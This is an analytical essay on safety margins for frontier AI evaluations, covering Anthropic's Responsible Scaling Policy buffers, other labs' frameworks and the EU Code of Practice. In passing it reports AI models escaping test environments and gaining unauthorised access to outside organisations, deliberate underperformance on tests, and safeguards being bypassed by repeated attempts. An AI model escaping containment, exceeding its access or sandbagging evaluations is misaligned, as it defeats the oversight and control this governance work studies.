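One objection is that a bound tied to stated conditions does not bound anything. Instead of showing that the model cannot do X, the developer now has to show that nobody will use 18 million tokens, invent better software or steal the weights. If those things are no easier to bound than capability, stating an envelope does not reduce the uncertainty. A developer could also choose a narrow envelope because the model passes within it.

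The second complaint is right, and the remedy is to compare the envelope with actual use. A bound for GPT-6.2 Astra that assumes reasoning is not retained would fail that comparison, because OpenAI's own products retain it.

The first complaint is partly right, but a provider can observe many of the conditions directly, which it can't do with a model's highest possible success rate at hacking. It can see how many tokens its customers use on a task, which tools they connect, what they upload for fine-tuning and what it charges them. It can also read about new software that other people have built. A change in any of these can prompt a reassessment before the bound fails. In the worked example, the developer could test the model again as soon as any customer uses 12 million tokens on one task, or whenever the price has fallen by a fifth.

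An unconditional claim rests on the same assumptions as a conditional one but doesn't list them, so readers can't tell which changes should prompt a new test. The low ARC-AGI-3 scores from the first half of 2026 depended on software that discarded the models' reasoning. Anyone who had treated this as a condition of the result would have known to retest with software that kept the reasoning.

However, a provider that monitors use can't directly observe a user's skill, or what the user does with the answers. Reassessment also takes time. ARC Prize lists its GPT-5.6 result under 9 July, and OpenAI published its explanation on 29 July, so for nearly three weeks the official score was the main public evidence of how well the model could play. A provider can restrict a hosted model within hours of a bad result, but once weights are released, the developer can only learn from a trigger that the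 bound has already failed.

Someone also has to revise the bound when a condition fails. Japan kept the same maximum magnitude for Tohoku on its hazard map even after the 2004 Sumatra earthquake had discredited the rule used to set it.

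## Anthropic's safety buffer, 2023 to 2026

When a developer tests its models only from time to time, its safety margin has to cover whatever happens between tests. In September 2023, Anthropic quantified that margin in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with security and deployment measures. The levels were loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic committed to pause training if a model's abilities were about to exceed what its existing measures could handle.

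Claude 2, then Anthropic's newest model, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The definition included anything the model could do after extra training, prompting or tool-building that cost less than 1% of what the original training cost, since someone who stole the weights could make the same improvements.

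### The fourfold interval and the sixfold buffer

Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the computation a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. If a company doubles its training computation and also finds a method that needs half as much computation for the same result, the new model has four times the effective compute of the old one. Anthropic planned to infer effective compute from measurements such as the loss on a test set.

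Anthropic planned to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Models come in discrete sizes and good tests take time, so a model could pass the danger level before anyone noticed. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected dangerous abilities to appear.

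Let $C^*$ be the effective compute at which the dangerous ability appears. The tests trigger at $C^*/6$. In the worst case, a model is tested just short of that point, passes, and grows fourfold before the next test:

$$4 \times \frac{C^*}{6} = \frac{C^*}{1.5}$$

In the worst case, which the buffer was meant to cover, a factor of 1.5 then remains for everything else. The central estimate is a factor of three, because the median overshoot is a factor of two if the trigger point is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale.

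To place a trigger at a sixth of the danger level, Anthropic had to know how test results change with effective compute. For self-replication, it listed five example tasks, including building a fake copy of Anthropic's service that steals customers' access keys. A model would reach the trigger by passing at least half of them. Anthropic called the 50% mark conservative and said it implemented the buffer, but gave no calculation connecting 50% with a factor of six.

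How much effective compute separates the 50% trigger from the danger level depends on how fast scores rise. Suppose the ability becomes dangerous when a model passes 90% of the tasks. If the pass rate rises by 50 percentage points with every tenfold increase in effective compute, going from 50% to 90% takes 6.3 times as much compute. If it rises by 100 points, it takes only 2.5 times as much, and a model could go from below the trigger to past the danger level between two tests.

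With only five tasks, the result also depends a lot on chance. One success in ten tries counted as a pass, so a model with a 10% chance of success on each independent try passes each task 65% of the time and has a 23% chance of passing fewer than three of the five. Anthropic described the tasks as placeholders and intended to improve them.

### What the remaining factor of 1.5 had to cover

Testing used up some of the remaining buffer, because training could continue while the evaluators worked. If a training run uses compute at a steady rate and testing begins on day 60, the model reaches 1.5 times its tested compute on day 90, so a month of testing would use up all of the remaining buffer.

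Better elicitation after the test would also use up the buffer. In a footnote to the next version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic informally estimates such gains at a factor of three a year. The table compares gains at that rate with the 1.5. It also includes a single technique with a compute-equivalent gain of five, a gain that most techniques in Tom Davidson's 2023 survey exceeded. A figure below 1 in the last column means the model is past the danger level.

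| Improvement after the test | Factor | What remains of the 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three months of ordinary gains | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| Six months of ordinary gains | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| A year of ordinary gains | 3 | 0.5 |
| One technique worth five times the compute | 5 | 0.3 |

In the worst case, the buffer covered ordinary gains until the next three-monthly test, with little to spare, if training stopped during the tests. It could not cover a major new technique, or an old one that the evaluators had failed to use. Retesting also doesn't help if a model is stolen, because whoever has it can keep improving it. At a factor of three a year, those improvements would use up the 1.5-fold buffer in about four and a half months.

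The policy acknowledged that nobody could yet set a true upper bound on what a generative model can do, and asked evaluators to use techniques close to the best available. If Anthropic later found that it had underestimated a released model, it would stop offering the model to new customers and look for serious risks among existing customers. Anthropic expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

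The sixfold buffer can also be expressed as time. In the 2024 footnote, yearly growth is about 35 times, the product of 4.2 times from training compute, 2.8 times from better algorithms and 3 times from later improvements. At that pace, a factor of six is six months of progress, a factor of four is nearly five months, and the remaining factor of 1.5 is about six weeks. Claude Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the trend in hacking would correspond to a factor of about eight. This conversion is rough because it applies a general average from 2018 to 2024 to one skill in 2026, but it suggests that a single unusual release could have used up the entire buffer.

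### Why Anthropic dropped the number

Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed. In a review of the policy's first year, available on its page of updates, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.

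Under version 2.0, a model needed a full assessment if its effective compute had risen fourfold since the last one, or if six months of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no good way to measure the capability gains from these methods. It had doubled the interval from three months to six because the shorter one had pushed its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

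This is a reasonable trade if the extra time produces better tests. Three more months of ordinary gains amount to a factor of 1.32, and a test that leaves out step-by-step reasoning could easily underestimate a model by more than that. But the old buffer would have been too small for the new schedule, because a fourfold rise combined with six months of gains is a factor of 6.9.

Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement that staff argue that the model was far enough below each capability threshold. They had to identify the most likely routes to harm, show by testing that the model lacked the necessary skills, and show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get useful help from it. The tests had to include versions of the model without safety training. Staff also had to forecast informally how much the results would rise with further training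 and elicitation before the next assessment.

This attempt at a later-use bound was more ambitious than the sixfold buffer in one respect, because it specified the attacker. But it required only that the model be unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible techniques, and covering such advances is a large part of a margin's purpose. Anthropic said that it included some headroom in case someone stole or fine-tuned the model in the following months, but that estimating these future effects was very difficult given the state of research. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase, but the policy did not define how close the model had to be.

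### Claude Opus 4 and a threshold not ruled out

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had applied them. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in earlier models. It could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having established that the model had the ability.

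Anthropic was following a rule in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which had taken effect eight days earlier. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it treats the model as having passed that threshold. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipates that it could do this for a substantial period, with models that cannot be shown to be either close to the threshold or far enough below it.

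The rule compares the threshold with the upper end of the estimate instead of the middle. Greater uncertainty raises that upper end and brings it closer to the threshold, which gives the developer a reason to test well. The rule also doesn't need a figure like sixfold, so it avoids the calculation that Anthropic had found it could not do.

The main drawback is false alarms. If ten models each have a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability, and the developer cannot rule it out for any of them, it will protect all ten, and on average nine will not have needed it. Protection takes staff, and Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security standard to require 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. The deployment safeguards include classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations and can block legitimate biologists as well as attackers. Anthropic therefore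 exempts some trusted users.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed danger would do. Suppose "ruled out" means a probability below 5%, and the safeguards work perfectly. At exactly 5%, the safeguards are worthwhile if the harm would be at least 20 times as great as the burden of the safeguards. This is easy to accept for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. But the policy never gave a probability. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the case for ruling out the danger was good enough.

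A developer can also make the rule less burdensome by weakening the protections it triggers. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders (employees who have or can request access to systems that process the weights). Anthropic argued that this barely changed the risk, because amateurs seeking weapons were more likely to get past the public product's safeguards than to obtain stolen weights. The argument is plausible, but the change came a week before the standard first applied to a model, which invites suspicion.

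The rule is much harder to follow when the next set of safeguards is not ready. By February 2026 Anthropic was having trouble with a different threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling out the ability was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered some of the same topics as the safety argument it would have had to make if the model had crossed the threshold.

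### Buffers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If both companies had used Anthropic's sixfold buffer, OpenAI's interval would have left a threefold margin in the worst case, and DeepMind's would have left none.

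Neither company published an equivalent of the sixfold figure. DeepMind relies on its alert levels, which serve the same purpose as Anthropic's early triggers and also fail if a model improves too much between tests. OpenAI has taken an approach closer to the Opus 4 rule. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the "High" level in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

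### Version 3 and its updates

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no fourfold trigger and no required distance below a threshold. The table lists the versions up to July 2026 and the changes that matter most for the margin.

| Version | In effect from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Tests at every fourfold rise and every three months, sixfold buffer |
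| 2.0 | October 2024 | Fourfold rise or six months, argument in place of the buffer |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Separate thresholds for automating junior research and for greatly accelerating progress |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports in place of the fourfold trigger |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer research threshold, explicit freedom to pause |
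| 3.2 | April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Research threshold revised again |

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' abilities, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, it grows 2.4-fold in three months and 5.9-fold in six. The wait for a published analysis will probably be shorter after a big jump in capability, because Anthropic also has to publish one when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

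Anthropic attributes the rewrite mainly to a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said that it could not commit to acting on its own to follow those recommendations.

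Anthropic firmly commits to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that could dramatically accelerate research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe. Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is level with a careless rival, though a company would be most tempted to use up its safety margin in a close race.

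GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defender of the change with inside knowledge of the company expected the loss of hard commitments to upset some people, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. The 2024 version supports this, as a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another company passed a threshold without equivalent measures. The older promise was therefore weaker than it looked, but it still made pausing the default and required Anthropic to justify an exception.

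Losing the sixfold figure matters less than losing the rule behind the Opus 4 decision. The figure never had good evidence behind it, and a long report can describe uncertainty better than a single factor can. Under the rule, which was in version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a threshold as passed unless it could show otherwise. Under version 3, the research threshold counts as met when Anthropic determines that it is, so doubt no longer triggers anything automatically.

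### The research threshold in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. The first is that the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, and this progress seems likely to accelerate further.

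Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold that year, and would grow 81-fold at double the rate. At twice the pace assumed in the 35-fold estimate, a sixfold buffer would last three months instead of six. A fixed buffer therefore gives a developer the least time when it would most need it. Anthropic admits that the threshold has proved difficult to put into practice. In July it decided that a steady overall pace would not count as meeting it, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

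METR, which had access to non-public data, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Under the rule in version 2.2, a plausible crossing would have been enough reason to act.

Five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing with the US securities regulator, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. Acting on a forecast is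 conservative, and it may give Anthropic some of the advance warning that the sixfold buffer was meant to provide. However, if the July models had crossed the threshold, the declaration came almost four months late, enough time for effective compute to triple at its average growth rate from 2018 to 2024.

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In 2024 Anthropic had relied on smooth improvement when it judged that the missing buffer posed minimal risk.

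On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause limits what outside users can do with new models, but does not by itself limit their use inside the company, where automated research would speed up progress.

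## The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

Anthropic could drop its numerical buffer because it had written the rule itself. In the European Union, official guidance for every developer of the most advanced models now includes a safety margin. This guidance is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The provisions on the margin are in the third chapter, which the Future of Life Institute has reproduced online as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

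That chapter covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years.

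A company that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and ITPro quotes its complaint that the Code goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Code still matters to Meta because, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, it also informs how the Commission judges the alternatives that non-signatories adopt.

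### What Measure 4.1 requires

Each signatory writes a framework that describes how it assesses and manages risk. It also writes a Model Report on each model for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

Measure 4.1 requires the framework to include risk tiers, which work like capability thresholds. Signatories must define the tiers in terms of capability, be able to measure them, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, a signatory can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

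The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be appropriate for the risk and account for possible limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas. The table gives the Code's examples for each area, with a case from earlier sections.

| Area | Examples in the Code | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk | Capability gains after the assessment | A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack that an earlier one had failed |
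| Risk assessments | Under-elicitation, past accuracy of similar assessments | GPT-4 Turbo scored far higher on Meta's security tests with better tools |
| Safeguards | Users circumvent, disable or subvert them | Llama-3.1-8B complied with most harmful requests after enough repeated attempts |

The three areas are compulsory, while the entries in the middle column are only examples. But it's hard to see how a signatory could account for uncertainty in its assessments without considering under-elicitation.

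The margin applies to risk as well as capability. A model can exceed a tier and still be acceptable if its safeguards are good enough, but the margin then has to cover the chance that those safeguards fail. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to make it acceptable before proceeding. The signatory may have to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

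### Elicitation, reference models and dates

Appendix 3.2 sets a minimum standard for elicitation. Evaluators must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the misusers in the signatory's own risk scenarios could. They must also give the model the kind of tools and software it will have in real use, and minimise the risk that it deliberately underperforms. These requirements push signatories beyond a tested-conditions bound and towards a later-use bound, in line with Barnett and Thiergart's argument about misuse.

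The Code doesn't say how capable those misusers are, but for protecting models against theft, it describes an outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Evaluation teams should have at least 20 working days for most tests. If a signatory assumed that misusers had the same number of people and the same time as this attacker to elicit a model's capabilities, and took "several months" to mean three, the misusers would have 30 person-months. An evaluation team with 20 working days, or about one month, would need about 30 people to put in as much work.

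Appendix 2.2 lets a signatory do less work on a model that is as safe as an earlier "reference" model. For example, the signatory can skip independent external evaluation. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of both general and dangerous abilities, apart from a negligible error or a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk. The signatory must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

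A new model may be more capable than an older one even if their scores are equal. If both models complete 40% of 200 tasks and the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% upper limit on the new model's advantage is about 8 points. To lower that limit to 2 points, the signatory would need about 3,250 tasks per model. The lightweight benchmarks that the Code allows for this purpose may not be that large.

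Measure 1.1 requires signatories to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Suppose a company sees a 50% chance of reaching the next tier by December 2027 and a 5% chance by March 2027. The March date is more useful for a safety margin, because the company needs its safeguards ready by then if it accepts only a 5% chance of being late. However, the Code doesn't require signatories to give an early percentile, and forecasters have often underestimated benchmark scores.

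### What signatories have to report

Under Measure 7.2, a signatory's Model Report must explain in detail why the risk is acceptable, including details of the safety margin. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold, and this list comes close to a declared envelope. If one of the conditions occurs, the signatory must update the report. Further training, new tools and more inference compute can also require an update if they materially change what the model can do.

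For its most capable models, a signatory must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Older models have no such schedule, although people may use them for years. If a margin covers six months of better tools and prompts, an older model's capabilities could later exceed it with no review scheduled, and the signatory would have to notice the change itself.

### Why the Code sets no number

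The Code gives no size, unit or confidence level for the margin. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, which doesn't determine how large the margin should be. It also lets signatories express risk in words such as "moderate", and nobody can calculate how far "moderate" is below "high".

There are good reasons not to impose one number. Anthropic had dropped its sixfold buffer less than a year earlier because nobody could predict how large it needed to be. The four compulsory risks also have no natural common unit, since a success rate at hacking is hard to compare with an effect on voters' opinions. A fixed number could also become outdated quickly. The chairs suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years, and effective compute would grow about 1,200-fold between reviews at the 35-fold yearly growth Anthropic estimated in 2024.

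The drawback is that companies set the standard by which regulators judge them. GovAI finds that providers have considerable discretion in evaluating and reporting biological risks, and that differences in methods, baselines and formats make the results hard to compare. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office is enforcing the rules using definitions it has little power over. Martino Lena would let companies keep choosing the definitions but make their choices visible through a public taxonomy. Discretion also lets a company in a close race choose a small safety margin.

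Leaving out numbers also undermines one of the Code's own examples, which is to consider the historical accuracy of similar assessments. Signatories can calculate coverage only if past assessments made predictions that could turn out wrong. If a company wrote "the margin is adequate" in twenty reports, it would have no stated bounds against which to count exceedances.

The reasons for flexibility are mostly reasons not to impose the same number on everyone. The Code could still require each signatory to state its own number, with a unit and a probability. The National Academies' redefinition of maximum rainfall is similar, but it leaves the choice of probability to public agencies. Under the Code, the developer would choose the probability, so the AI Office would still have to judge whether it was strict enough.

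### An illustrative margin

The following example is invented and is not an official method. A company's tier for hacking is a 50% success rate on a set of simulated attacks, and its new model succeeds on 15% of 300 tasks. The company converts the upper limit on this score into odds, as in the earlier correction for elicitation gaps, and multiplies them by two allowances:

$$O_U = O_S \times k_e \times k_g$$

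Here $O_S$ is the odds of success at the upper limit for sampling error, $k_e$ allows for better elicitation, and $k_g$ allows for improvements in tools and methods over the next six months.

| Step | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 0.18 | 15% |
| Upper limit for sampling error | 0.25 | 20% |
| Elicitation allowance, factor of 2 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Growth allowance, factor of 1.5 | 0.75 | 43% |
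| Risk tier | 1.00 | 50% |

The company sets the sampling limit and both allowances so that each has at most a 1 in 60 chance of being too small. The chance that any of the three is too small is then at most 5%, even if the errors are correlated. The company could report that, with 95% probability, the model will stay below 43% for six months. It would also state the conditions for this claim, for example that the model remains hosted, users cannot fine-tune it, and nobody spends more than 10 million tokens on a task.

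The result depends heavily on the elicitation allowance. With a factor of 3 instead of 2, the upper limit would be 53% and the model would fail. The three documented cases used earlier had factors of 9 to 47, though the first attempts in those cases were probably weaker. The "1 in 60" is also largely a judgment, because supporting it with past cases alone would take at least 59 comparable ones. Writing the calculation down lets a regulator see which figure to question.

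This bound assumes no safeguards. If the model had passed the tier, the company would also need an allowance for safeguards failing. Suppose a filter blocked 99% of harmful requests in tests but might block only 97% of those from skilled attackers. The share getting through could then triple, from 1% to 3%.

### Margins in published policies

METR (2025) offers companies a template for writing a framework. One item is "Includes appropriate safety margins", which a company using the template would still have to interpret.

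Outsiders may never see the details of a safety margin. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information. A Model Report summary must include high-level results and safeguards, but the Code doesn't specifically require it to include the margin.

The previous section described the current approaches at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. None of them is a numerical margin with a stated probability, though the unpublished Model Reports could contain one.

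### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself and require companies to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's website. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission prefers to hold technical discussions with companies first and use its formal powers when discussion is not enough.

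The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. All three are relevant to whether a margin is large enough, but she did not say how large one should be.

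The first serious dispute is about models that escaped their tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, and how an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was assessing both companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month.

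Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. Signatories of the Code have promised to continue developing a model, or release it, only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may be unable to enforce that margin during testing, when a developer knows least about what the model can do.

Official guidance could make the margin more precise. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which interprets the part of the Code on who inside a company is responsible for risk and includes a detailed checklist. No similar guidance seems to exist for Measure 4.1.

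The AI Office could also check a company's margin by running its own tests on the model. If the company in the example had reported an upper limit of 43% and the Office reached 48% under the same conditions, the limit would have been too low, and the Office would have found this while the model was still below the tier. The same result would not clearly contradict the company if it had reported only that its margin was appropriate.
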